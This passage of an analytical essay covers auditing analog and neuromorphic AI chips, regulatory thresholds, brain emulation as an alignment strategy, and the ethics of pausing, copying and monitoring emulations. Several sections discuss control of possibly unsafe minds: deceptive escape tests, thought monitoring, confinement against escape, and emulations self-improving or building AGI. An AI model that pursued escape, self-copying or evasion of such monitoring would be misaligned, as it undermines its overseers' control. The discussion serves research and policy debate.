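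### What analog circuits hide

An auditor of an analog chip has incomplete data to interpret, because the chip can measure only some of its signals at once and has to convert each one into digits. Suppose a chip has 100,000 internal voltages and ten converters that each take a microsecond per reading. Reading every voltage once takes 10 milliseconds, so a one-millisecond spike can start and end between two readings of the same voltage. More converters would help, but they take up space and use energy.

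Measuring a value can also change it. If a voltage is stored on a small capacitor, connecting an uncharged probe with a tenth of its capacitance draws off some of the charge and lowers the voltage by about 9%. An amplifier between the capacitor and the probe can reduce this effect, but designers have to build it into the chip.

Analog chips also lack an exact reference copy. An auditor can detect any changed bit in a digital model by comparing its file with the approved version. Analog chips differ from one another and drift even when nobody has tampered with them, so a small change in a conductance wouldn't by itself be evidence of tampering.

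| Case | Access | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Digital emulation | Every spike, voltage and weight | Any value, with exact replay |
| Digital neuromorphic chip | The same, if the software allows it | The same, if the software can also write the state |
| Analog neuromorphic chip | Digital settings exactly, physical quantities with some error | Inputs and programmed weights, without exact replay |
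| Living neural tissue | Activity from a small share of the cells | Light, electricity or drugs, while the tissue keeps changing |

The problem is worse if nobody designed the circuit. In a LessWrong post, Rager and Webster describe devices that engineers make by placing a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on a surface. The wires settle into a random network, and the junctions between them change as current flows. Each device has its own wiring, which engineers can observe only through a limited number of readout ports.

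Engineers usually leave such a network unchanged and train a simple program to interpret the signals at its ports. Rager and Webster consider the unknown wiring a major obstacle to interpretability, but most of what the system has learned here is in the simple program, which an auditor can read. The wiring would be a more serious obstacle if the wires themselves learned over long periods. They describe existing networks as having mostly short-term memory, and say they knew of no method for training them purely by changing their junctions and connections.

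In *The ethics of analog AI*, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of explanation. One traces the exact internal steps that led to a result. This is hard for analog systems because their states are continuous and noise makes their runs difficult to repeat. The other explains which parts of a system do what and how they work together. Kiener and colleagues think future analog systems could be easier to explain in this second way if engineers gave them specialised modules like those of a brain.

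This advantage would come from the modules, not from analog computation, and engineers can build digital systems with modules too. Modules help most when the auditor has the designer's plan. The microprocessor had clearly separated modules, but the neuroscience methods still failed to explain what those modules did.

### Rules written for ordinary AI

Many AI rules rely on assumptions that may not hold for brain-like systems. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) identify three: that more computing means more risk, that auditors can inspect a model's weights, and that developers can list its training data.

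According to Kashif and colleagues, the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as its threshold for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They also cite a 2023 US executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The paper describes these figures as operations per second, but the thresholds count the total operations used in training.

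A human brain shows how poorly such a threshold fits. If each of its 170 trillion synapses receives one spike a second, then in 30 years it handles

170 × 10¹² × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 30 years ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ spikes

Rager and Webster estimate from a test on handwritten digits that one such event is equivalent to about ten ordinary operations. By that estimate, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the EU threshold. A neuromorphic system that learned as much as an adult human, and in the same way, could therefore stay below the threshold.

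An emulation's operation count depends on its software. By the earlier estimates, a program that updates every synapse at every step performs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would reach 10²⁵ operations in about eight days. An event-driven version would take about a year. Both figures assume that regulators count running time as training because the emulation learns as it runs. Its original weights would come from a scan rather than from training in the usual sense.

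The paper's evidence on this point is weaker. It cites IBM's NorthPole chip, which ran a language model with three billion parameters about 73 times as efficiently as an H100. But this comparison measures the energy used to run an existing model, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a powerful model on a neuromorphic chip without reaching the threshold.

The other two assumptions fail mainly when a chip keeps learning after its release. Its weights may change after an auditor approves them. The chip may also have learned from sounds or images that nobody recorded, in which case its owner can't produce the list of training data that Kashif and colleagues say the EU Act requires for high-risk systems. Kashif and colleagues conclude that neuromorphic systems resist every usual kind of audit. That is too broad, because most neuromorphic processors don't learn on the chip, and owners of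 digital ones can generally read out the weights.

Kiener and colleagues discuss how the EU Act's other requirements for high-risk systems would apply to analog AI. Risk management would require more frequent checks and recalibration, and limits on where people may use a system. Developers would also have to show that the system stays accurate as it ages and conditions change. For human oversight, operators would need simple limits on acceptable behaviour and clear instructions for what to do when a chip exceeds them. This seems workable for a chip with one fixed task, but acceptable behaviour is much harder to define for a general-purpose system.

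Kashif and colleagues propose two new measurements, one of which is the energy a chip needs to produce an answer on a standard task. They report about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for a graphics processor of similar accuracy. This is useful for comparing efficiency but is a poor measure of danger, because a harmless digit reader and a much more capable system could use the same energy on that task.

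The more promising proposal is the weight-change ratio:

ratio = weights changed during a period ÷ all weights

Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a synapse's weight, so an auditor could calculate the share of weights that change in a given period without seeing the weights themselves. If 12,000 of a chip's 120 million weights change in an hour, the share is 0.01%. A sudden rise to 5% could mean that the chip is adapting to new conditions or that someone has tampered with it, and the operators could restrict the chip until they had tested it again.

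The ratio doesn't show how much each weight changed or what the change did. At 0.01% an hour, learning could alter every weight in a little over a year without causing a sudden rise in the ratio. Regulators could therefore also require a new audit once the changes added up to a set total. The flags would still miss a memristor that drifted by itself, because no learning rule would have acted on it.

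Kashif and colleagues also want chips to have protected audit logs and fixed energy limits. Such a log could record the flags in a form that is hard for the chip's owner to alter. Manufacturers would have to include the log in the chip's design, since an auditor can't add measuring circuits to a finished chip.

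## Brain emulation as a route to safer AI

Auditors have trouble telling what an unfamiliar system is trying to do, so one proposal is to copy a mind that already has human goals. Supporters think emulated people could help with AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) or do work that would otherwise go to less predictable AI. Critics reply that the research would mostly help others build dangerous AI sooner, or that emulations would arrive too late to help.

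Both sides mainly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the superintelligence that might follow it.

### The case for emulated researchers

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A faithful emulation of a person keeps that person's values.
2. Its operators can run it faster than a brain, or run many copies at once.
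3. Emulated researchers could therefore do decades of alignment work in a few years.
4. They would also be safer helpers than an AI built from scratch, because they started out as people.

Salamon illustrates the value of speed with an arms race. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building the atomic bomb. If a country had the same lead in emulation and could run its researchers a thousand times as fast as a biological brain, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time before its rival caught up. She adds that people could design safeguards for emulations in advance, because emulations would behave more or less like humans. Emulated researchers would also speed up whenever computers did, which would help them keep track of the AI programs they were studying.

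The best-known recent plan comes from the computer scientist David Dalrymple (davidad), who outlined a way to emulate people before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he discusses it with Sandberg and with Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. The organiser compares the plan with OpenAI's project at the time to build an automated alignment researcher. Both would produce a lot of research quickly, but an emulation might come with a better guarantee of good values.

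Some supporters go further and think that any well-aligned AI would have to contain something close to an emulation. Suppose an AI works for Ana, from the earlier example. Her preferences may depend on so much of her mind that the AI would need a very detailed model of her to predict them in unfamiliar situations. On this view, aligning the AI with Ana would gradually upload her. This claim seems too strong for most practical purposes, since a good doctor can serve patients whose minds she knows only slightly. The claim is more plausible for an AI that would reshape Ana's whole world without asking her again.

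### How many researchers, and how fast

Early emulations probably could not run a thousand times as fast as a brain. As an earlier section explained, an emulation on 20,000 chips could run at most about five times as fast, so Salamon's four-year lead would give 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000.

The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also calculates how many emulations the world's AI chips could run, using a forecast of total supply in H100 equivalents. The last column below repeats the calculation using the 44,000 to 68,000 chips that each emulation would need to keep all its synapses and be able to learn.

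| End of year | H100 equivalents | Emulations on all chips (memo) | On 1% of chips (memo) | On 1% of chips, at 44,000 to 68,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 | 2 to 4 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 | 5 to 9 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 | 14 to 22 |

According to the memo, 1% of the world's chips at the end of 2026 could run 20 emulations. At five times normal speed, they would do about as much thinking as 100 people. That could matter if it matched the work of the 100 best alignment researchers alive, but it is far less thinking than a new civilisation would do.

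Emulations would also be very expensive. At the memo's central figure of $40,000 per hour to run, an hour of emulated work costs between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. According to the memo, emulations would therefore probably be useful only for tasks that specifically require a human.

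Chips will get cheaper, and developers might distil an emulation into a much smaller network. But this functional copy might match the person's behaviour over the next few seconds without matching how their beliefs would change over a year. We'd want a copy that serves as a trusted researcher to reproduce those changes too.

### An emulation that can't learn

Dalrymple's plan has a more basic limitation. He argues that a scan can leave out most of the brain's chemistry because people react so quickly. Single neurons must respond even faster, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. The rest of a quick reaction must be electrical, and voltages exist only across membranes. He concludes that a scan needs to capture the membranes and synapses, including the proteins in them that control ion flow. He was about 70% confident that those proteins would delay the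 project, because nobody can yet label enough kinds of them at once.

This may be a good argument about a three-second reaction, but research takes much longer. In the comments on the dialogue, the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen pointed out that thinking for more than five minutes may require synapses to change. Another participant suggested imagining that a gold medallist is uploaded just before the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the synapses frozen. The emulation might still do well, since most of the learning happened during months of practice. But AI models have since learned to solve such problems too, and a frozen emulation couldn't spend months getting good at a new subject.

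Dalrymple agreed that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. They could still be useful if people can divide hard problems into small pieces and pass written notes from one short-lived worker to the next. He was unsure whether this works for research. Even if the emulations could learn, he didn't think the plan would save the world, and he said this was partly why he was no longer pursuing it.

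### Whose values would it have?

Even a perfect emulation would have one person's values, which other people may not share. The LessWrong essay *3. Uploading* (2023) gives Stalin as an example. It argues that human societies need locks and police because people aren't aligned with one another, and that a truly aligned system would have no selfish desires at all. Very few people are like that, and power tends to make people worse.

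The essay's main concern is that if emulated people can make themselves more intelligent, they could end up in a race where whoever improves fastest dominates everyone else, including the other emulations. The author thinks only an aligned superintelligence could police such a society, so people would have to solve AI alignment before they could safely upload anyone. If that's right, emulation can't be the way to solve alignment.

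This objection is strong against letting emulations enhance themselves without limits, but weaker against using a small group of emulated researchers who work at five times human speed on someone else's computers. Institutions already get useful work out of selfish people, and most people have a conscience. These researchers should be compared with the AI that would otherwise do the work, which might have no concern for people at all.

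Choosing the researchers would be difficult, though. The scan kills the volunteer, and the emulation might not work. One commenter on the dialogue expected this to attract fanatics. Others replied that astronauts and mountaineers also accept serious risks, and that people who were already dying might volunteer. A project would need volunteers who were trustworthy and good at alignment research, and there may not be many.

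### How values could change

A person's emulation might have good values at first and lose them later. Salamon warns that people who edit an emulated brain could quickly make it inhuman. Brains aren't built in separate modules that engineers can upgrade one at a time, so a change meant to improve memory could also affect sympathy or patience. Suppose an emulation makes 100 improvements to itself, each with a 1% chance of damaging its values. The chance that none of them damages its values is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Operators could use snapshots to undo a bad change, but only if they noticed it.

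Competition could favour changes that make emulations less human. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, raised the possibility of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. An owner might accept the loss of some of an emulation's humanity if it made the emulation better at its job.

The emulation might also be less human from the start than it seems. Sandberg distinguishes human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look and behave like people but work differently inside. We know roughly how real human minds go wrong, which is their advantage. Sandberg is fairly optimistic that researchers could tell the two kinds of system apart by checking whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as a biological brain's. He also suspects that the simplest way for a system to imitate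 a mind in many respects is to have one.

To test the scanning process, Sandberg suggests starting with an artificial network that does a known computation. Researchers would convert it into realistic model neurons, arrange these like brain tissue and generate a fake scan. If their software couldn't recover the original computation from the scan, the software wouldn't work on a brain either. Sandberg calls the method great but eventually limited. It would presumably miss any biology the designers hadn't thought to include.

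Modellers may be tempted to fill the gaps in an emulation with machine learning. Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that this weakens the claim that the emulation would have human values. Suppose modellers don't know how neurons change over a day, so they train a substitute rule until the whole system learns well. Many rules could achieve that, and most would differ from the one human brains use. The result might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly turn into something else.

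The same concern applies to proposals that skip the scan and train a network to imitate a person from recordings of speech, actions and brain activity. Dalrymple thought brain recordings would be slightly better training data than words alone, because they reveal more about what produces the behaviour. But he and Thiergart both worried that the network might go wrong in situations unlike those in its training. Predicting a person's choices can also be harder than making them. If Ana chooses tea 70% of the time, a simulation of her only has to pick a drink, while a network trained to predict her has to estimate that probability. Training might therefore produce a good predictor that isn't much like Ana.

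### Partial emulations come first

Benson-Tilsen's larger argument is that research aimed at whole-brain emulation does harm long before it succeeds. He thinks a true human emulation would be very valuable, and probably worth its risks. His objection is to what researchers would have to discover on the way:

1. Some parts of the brain are much harder to measure and model than others, so progress will be gradual.
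2. Well before anyone can emulate a whole person, researchers will be able to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent.
3. AI developers will take those results, or the tools behind them, and combine them with their own methods.
4. The resulting AI will have some of the brain's abilities without human values.
5. Most projects will stop somewhere along this path, so on average they make things worse.

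He uses "partial emulation" to mean anything that captures a useful piece of how the brain works, even a very accurate model of a single neuron. He thinks partial emulations are harmful anywhere between 5% and 95% of the way to a human emulation.

Even an emulated mouse might be dangerous. A commenter suggested that a careful project would start with one, but Benson-Tilsen replies that someone else could copy the mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times over and train it as an AI system. Nobody knows whether this would work. Evolution did produce larger brains from smaller ones, but a simulated cortex a thousand times the size of a mouse's might be unstable.

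He also considers ways to avoid the problem. He doubts that a secret project could keep its methods from leaking, since it would need many specialists for many years. In principle, researchers could copy a brain without understanding it, but they would need to test their methods on small pieces, and a method that copies a whole brain can also copy part of one. They could leave learning out of the emulation, but he thinks a person who lasts only a minute would be about as useful as the language models we already have.

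Benson-Tilsen names Flourish as a company that would use such results. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the start-up is developing brain-inspired AI models that it wants to use far less power than language models. Investors valued it at $2.5 billion, and Bezos supplied about a fifth of the funding. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting to collect data to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. He also mentions the Astera Institute's neuroscience programme. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade studying how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour.

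These investments show that people would use partial results. They also weaken the case against any one emulation project, since well-funded groups may make the same discoveries without it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that if Flourish or another group had already worked out the brain's most important algorithms, a fast emulation project would add little danger and might be worth trying.

### Do AI developers need the brain?

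The memo's author thinks the effect on AI would be tiny. An appendix lists 20 major ideas in deep learning and credits neuroscience with a strong influence on only two, the neural network itself (1958) and the convolutional network used for images (1989). It puts neuroscience's share of current AI progress at about 3%. A $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7% of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, so the speed-up is

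0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days. But Benson-Tilsen expects little transfer from neuroscience so far, because brain emulation has made little progress. His claim is about a project close to succeeding, and an average over past neuroscience is weak evidence about such a project. The memo's estimate is better evidence about a modest grant today than about a serious attempt to emulate a person.

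At the workshop that Wiley summarises, Sandberg and Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because an emulation can reproduce neurons without anyone understanding the algorithms they carry out. Salamon was less sure. She noted that the main inputs to emulation, which she identified as faster hardware, better brain imaging and computational neuroscience, also help people build brain-like AI. She left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would benefit more.

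Another reply is that AI companies are advancing quickly anyway. Benson-Tilsen answers that if AI already has every important ability of the human brain, an emulated researcher adds little. If AI still lacks one of them, emulation research will put that ability into a computer, where AI developers can use it.

The dilemma is a good objection to using emulations for their intelligence. It is a weaker objection to using them for their values, because an emulation no smarter than existing AI could still be worth having if people had better reason to trust it. The memo argues that they might not, because developers can inspect and test language models extensively, whereas small errors in the simulated brain chemistry might leave an emulated person effectively drunk or insane. It adds that people can learn what humans value by asking living humans.

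### The case for mapping brains

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and brain-like AI, agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim for a full human emulation, but not about mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that neuroscientists have already studied in tens of thousands of papers. A map of the wiring, or connectome, would add only a little to that research, because it is a snapshot and doesn't show how the brain learns.

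Byrnes thinks innate drives, by contrast, depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, a rate at which 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups were worth studying first, though it wouldn't explain what each one does. Byrnes hopes to learn how the brain produces compassion, and then to give AI something similar.

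He also thinks this knowledge would do little to speed up AI. Developers can build a powerful system without knowing how human kindness works, so they have little reason to study it, and people who care about safety have to do that research themselves.

Benson-Tilsen is cautiously open to this but has two objections. AI safety researchers have often accepted a small risk of speeding up AI in exchange for progress on alignment, and he thinks the results have been bad. Funders couldn't tell the good projects from the harmful ones in advance. He also suspects that research that avoids the core of how intelligence works will be too limited to solve alignment.

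Byrnes seems right that a poor record isn't enough to reject every new project without looking at the details. His own proposal is specific enough to test. It would be supported if a complete mouse connectome helped researchers find the circuits behind social drives but revealed little new about learning in the cortex. Even if researchers could explain compassion in a mouse or a person, someone would still have to build the equivalent into a very different kind of system.

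### Which would come first?

Timing is the biggest practical problem for using emulations. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say that progress on emulation is modest compared with progress on AI, and that human emulation may not be feasible for decades. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation, given earlier, is the late 2040s.

Forecasts for AGI vary a lot, even among people who think about both technologies. The memo, written in 2026, forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten (about 2031 to 2036). In an exchange that year, Byrnes put the chance that AGI takes more than 20 years not far below 50%, while Benson-Tilsen put it above 50%.

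Emulation would come at least a decade too late on the memo's forecast. It could arrive at about the same time as AGI if Benson-Tilsen's forecast and Schons's optimistic date are both right. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by 2040, or by 2050 with less money, so even his more limited project depends on AI not advancing too fast.

Advanced AI could help build emulations, but the memo estimates that building them would still take about a year or more, because much of the work is physical and has to be done in order.

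| Step | What limits its speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons change | Cultured neurons have to mature before each round of experiments | At least one to three months per round |
| Test the method on a mouse | Researchers have to scan the brain, build the model and correct mistakes | At least several months |
| Prepare the human brain | Chemicals have to soak in and the gel has to swell | Several weeks |
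| Scan it | The number of microscopes | One year with 16,000, or three months with 64,000 |

The memo gives a very optimistic total of six months, assuming that some of the work runs in parallel and that about $10 billion of equipment is available. Its more realistic estimate is over a year. It also assumes the faster microscopes discussed earlier, which don't exist yet. A superintelligence might invent a better method. The memo's author doubts this, since any method must read an enormous amount of detail from deep inside the brain, but admits to not searching very hard for alternatives.

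During that year, AI would keep improving unless people held it back. The memo therefore concludes that emulations could matter mainly if governments agreed to a worldwide pause on more advanced AI and kept it going until emulations were ready. Earlier investment would help only by making them ready sooner. If the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulations take T months to build, then having them Δ months earlier makes a difference with a probability of about

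h · Δ · e^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T, meaning that the pause lasts about as long as the work on average. The memo estimates that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months. With T = 12, the probability is then (1/12) × 0.3 × e⁻¹, or about 0.9%. The author lowers this to 0.3% because the timing would rarely be ideal. The memo also gives a 1% chance that the world both agrees to a pause and has a real use for emulations, and assumes that having them in time would then cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

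0.01 × 0.003 × 0.10 = 0.000003

So $100 million would reduce the total risk by about three in a million. All the inputs are guesses, and assuming a pause is 20 times as likely would make the result 20 times as high. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that governments would be more willing to restrict other AI if they had emulations as an alternative.

Salamon calls having emulation before AGI an unstable state, because emulated researchers could also build AGI, and do it faster than biological researchers can.

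### What each conclusion depends on

Whether an emulation project is worth attempting depends on the benefit of success, the harm from a partial result, and the chance of succeeding in time. Suppose success would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, while a project that stalled with a partial result would raise it by one point. The project then reduces risk on balance if its chance of success is above 1/21, or about 5%. If stalling would instead raise the chance of catastrophe by five points, the chance of success has to be above 20%. On current forecasts, even a 5% chance of finishing before AGI looks optimistic.

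| Conclusion | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|
| Emulated researchers would make AI safer | They can learn without losing their values, there are enough of them, and nobody builds dangerous AI before they finish |
| Emulation research does more harm than good | Partial results give AI developers something they wouldn't soon find for themselves, and most projects leak or stall |
| Mapping brains is worthwhile without emulation | Wiring reveals more about innate drives than about learning, and AI takes long enough for the results to be useful |
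| Emulation will hardly affect AI risk | AGI comes within about 20 years, no long pause follows, and AI developers need little from neuroscience |

A long pause in AI development would strengthen the case for emulation by giving researchers time to finish it. It would also strengthen the case against, because emulation research is a way of discovering new AI algorithms, as Benson-Tilsen points out. A government that banned AI development while funding brain emulation might fund a discovery that leads to the end of the ban.

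## Moral limits on pausing, copying and auditing

A volunteer who agreed to a brain scan to help with AI safety would wake up in a system that other people could pause, copy, reset and inspect. If the emulation is a moral patient, meaning that its interests count for its own sake, any of those operations might wrong it. Bradley and Saad think the conflict between making such a system safe and treating it decently is serious enough to justify delaying its development.

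### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad imagine a company called OpenMind that builds a human emulation around 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The emulation, Emma, starts out as an average of many brains, and for a long time her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis. Engineers adjust her by trial and error until she thinks clearly, and then find out whether she is safe.

They trick her into believing she has escaped, and give her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, alter her and test her again. They stage betrayals and bereavements to see whether her values hold, and make her afraid of unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. They also keep returning her to states in which she works well. For office work, the best state is thinking she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

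Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs her. Six of them come from ordinary safety work:

| What OpenMind does | Possible wrong | Why it is hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes copies during development | Destruction | Someone would have to keep every copy indefinitely |
| Stages painful events | Suffering | Her values have to hold under stress |
| Hides that she is in a test | Deception | She could behave well only while being tested |
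| Monitors her thoughts | Surveillance | OpenMind needs to know how she thinks when she feels unobserved |
| Edits her beliefs and goals | Brainwashing | Nobody can write good values in from the start |
| Keeps her in a sealed laboratory | Confinement | She might escape before anyone knows whether she is safe |

The others are creating her for the company's own purposes, making her work without fair terms, limiting her abilities and giving her no political voice. The argument runs roughly as follows:

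1. A human emulation would probably be a moral patient, or at least have a real chance of being one.
2. Making it safe would probably involve treatment that would be gravely wrong if anyone did it to a human.
3. Developers can't easily avoid that treatment or justify it.
4. Creating a powerful emulation without making it safe would also be wrong.
5. Developers should therefore delay such systems until they have solved these problems.

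Bradley and Saad don't claim that Emma's story is likely, or that nobody could ever align an emulation ethically. They consider two defences of OpenMind, one of which is that the company could make up for the harm by giving Emma a lot of pleasure. They reply that few companies would pay for this, just as most farms don't give their animals a good life, and that a later gift doesn't undo a wrong. Giving Emma pleasure also wouldn't help the copies already deleted.

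The other defence is that a less scrupulous company would build Emma if OpenMind didn't. They answer that if every company reasoned this way, the result would be the race they all feared. That is true, but it doesn't show what one company should do if its rivals will race anyway. The argument for delay is strongest before anyone has built an emulation. Once an unsafe one exists, its creators must alter it, confine it or take the risk.

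### How sure we would have to be

The argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to assign at least a 50% chance that she is conscious and has moral interests. They consider it unreasonable, on current evidence, to assign less than a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to a human's. In a 2020 survey they cite, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the possibility of future conscious AI, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it.

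Bradley and Saad say that even a 1% chance that emulations matter morally makes the expected harm enormous, because Emma, the emulation in their story, goes through about ten million subjective years of refinement before her first release. That figure is fictional. If 20 early emulations ran at five times human speed for two years, they would live through a total of 200 years, and a 1% chance that those years mattered morally would be equivalent, in expectation, to two years of a person's life. This is still too much to impose without a good reason. Bradley and Saad point out that nobody would accept a 1% risk of serious harm from an airline.

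Animal emulations will raise the problem sooner. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers would treat a virtual animal as they should treat the living one. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as writing that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching an emulated mouse's tail. That remark is about the experimenter's character, and might also apply to someone who tortured a doll. The principle is more useful because it would require a laboratory that needs permission for a painful experiment on a mouse to get permission for the same experiment on an emulated mouse.

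*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that two beings deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and that some possible AIs would not differ from us in any such way. *Animus*, which discusses animals that carry human brain tissue, likewise holds that what matters is how a brain functions, not whether it is made of carbon or silicon. Supporters of integrated information theory would disagree, because they think the hardware can determine whether a system has any experience at all.

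Sandberg's principle works well for pain, but it gives little help with operations that only an emulation can undergo. No one has had to decide how to treat a living mouse that could be copied or returned to an earlier state, so there is no precedent to follow.

### Pausing

Pausing an emulation of Ana, the woman in the earlier examples, would presumably pause her experience too. If she resumes where she left off, an hour's pause is about as bad for her as a dreamless nap. A ten-year pause is worse, even though she doesn't feel it, because her friends have aged and her job is gone. Gizmodo reports a talk in which Sandberg asked whether emulations have a right to run in real time, so that they can take part in life with people outside the computer.

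The greater danger is that nobody resumes her. Running an early emulation would be very expensive, while a paused one needs only storage, so an owner short of money would have a strong incentive to pause her and keep postponing the restart. If there were a 2% chance each year that the owner went bankrupt or lost the file, her chance of surviving 50 years in storage would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

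A short pause therefore seems easy to justify when operators suspect danger, as long as someone is responsible for restarting the emulated person and has the money to do it. Police can detain a suspect on much weaker evidence than a court needs to impose a long sentence, and a similar rule could apply to pauses.

### Deleting and resetting

Suppose operators copy Ana's emulation at noon, run both copies in different rooms, and delete one at one o'clock. On Parfit's view, nearly everything that matters in her survival continues in the other copy, so the main loss is an hour of memories. On the biological view, neither copy is Ana, but each may be a person, and the operators may have killed one. Bradley and Saad count deleting a whole copy of Emma as destroying a person, though they allow that a person may survive having memories erased.

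Deletion can be hard to distinguish from memory loss. If operators pause one of two identical copies at noon, run the other until one o'clock and then delete it, they are left with one emulation in its noon state. They would have the same result if they had run a single emulation until one o'clock and then reset it to a noon snapshot. If the reset only makes the emulation forget an hour, it is hard to see why the deletion counts as a death.

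How much the surviving state leaves out therefore matters more. Losing an hour is minor for most people, but losing ten years of friendships, skills and changes of mind would be much closer to death, whether the operators called it a deletion or a reset. There is probably no sharp line between a minor loss and one close to death.

This defence is weakest in the cases that matter most for safety. Operators would usually delete a copy because its values had changed, so the surviving copy wouldn't share what the deleted one had come to care about. The copy might also plead for its life before it was deleted. Shulman expected some emulations to accept deletion for a cause, but a copy that had abandoned the cause would no longer have that reason to accept it.

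Operators could archive the copy instead. If one weight in 10,000 had changed since the last full snapshot, recording which 17 billion weights had changed and their new strengths would take about 7 bytes each:

170 × 10¹² × 0.0001 × 7 bytes ≈ 120 gigabytes

This leaves out the copy's momentary activity but is tiny compared with a full snapshot of several petabytes. Bradley and Saad object that backups add more cases of wrongful creation, and that it is unclear when to make them or how to ensure that nobody eventually destroys them. The objection about creation seems weak for a file that nobody runs, since it has no experiences. But the worry about eventual destruction is justified, for the same reason as with a long pause.

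### Testing many copies

If each of the 300 trials described earlier puts a separate copy through ten minutes of distress, the total is 50 hours. For 30,000 trials, it is 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months. The short duration for each copy doesn't excuse the total, just as it wouldn't excuse a hospital that gave 300 patients ten minutes of needless pain each.

Some people doubt that running exactly the same computation twice produces twice as much experience. If they are right, an exact replay of a failed test to find its cause might add no suffering. That wouldn't justify the 300 trials, though, because testers have to vary them, which gives each copy its own experience.

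Testers could cut the total by stopping at the first failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, they would need about 95 trials on average instead of 300. But an emulation that never misbehaved would still have to go through all 300.

OpenMind could also watch for brain states linked to pain and keep Emma out of them. Bradley and Saad think this would be unreliable, because much of her training puts her in states that no human brain has been in. The method should work better for an emulation of one healthy person, whose states would be more familiar. But some tests, such as those that check whether grief changes Emma's values, need real distress.

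Copying also exposes an emulation to people outside the laboratory. In his talk, Sandberg raised the possibility of bootleg copies and disputes over who owns a brain scan. A thief could mistreat a stolen copy of Ana for years without the original knowing, so good security protects her as well as the public.

### Reading a mind

Auditors who record Ana's full state have access to everything she remembers, including what her friends told her in confidence. Bradley and Saad compare constant monitoring of Emma's thoughts to life under an extreme totalitarian regime.

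How much privacy she loses depends on how much the auditors can understand. Nobody yet knows how to read her thoughts from a log of her neurons' spikes. If interpretability research succeeds, auditors would learn far more from the same log, and she would have less privacy.

Auditors could limit the intrusion by having a program check the activity for signs of one particular plan and report only yes or no, while the raw data stayed sealed unless an independent body agreed to open it. This would protect her secrets from most people, though she would still have to live with the checking. The method also depends on knowing what to look for, and an auditor who fears an unknown problem will want to read more.

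### Consent and its limits

A natural reply to all this is that Ana agreed to it before the scan. Emma has no equivalent, since OpenMind built her from thousands of people and none of them could speak for her. Bradley and Saad discuss getting consent from Emma herself and find several problems:

- She can't consent to the process that first makes her able to consent.
- She can't give informed consent while OpenMind deceives her about her situation.
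- The engineers shape her wishes, so her agreement may be something they produced.
- She changes so much during training that agreement at one stage may not hold at the next.

Ana avoids some of these problems. Her wishes formed in an ordinary human life, and she could agree in advance to surprise tests, much as an employee can agree to random inspections. But she would be agreeing to something nobody has experienced, and if the emulation is a different person, she would be consenting on someone else's behalf.

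The emulation may also come to disagree with her. People who volunteer for medical research can normally withdraw, but an emulation can't leave the computer. If there are several copies, one might agree to a further test while another refuses, and neither has an obvious right to decide for both.

Snapshots make consent easy to abuse. Suppose a copy has a 20% chance of agreeing to a dangerous test. If the operators restore it after every refusal and ask again in slightly different words, the chance of at least one yes in ten attempts is

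1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

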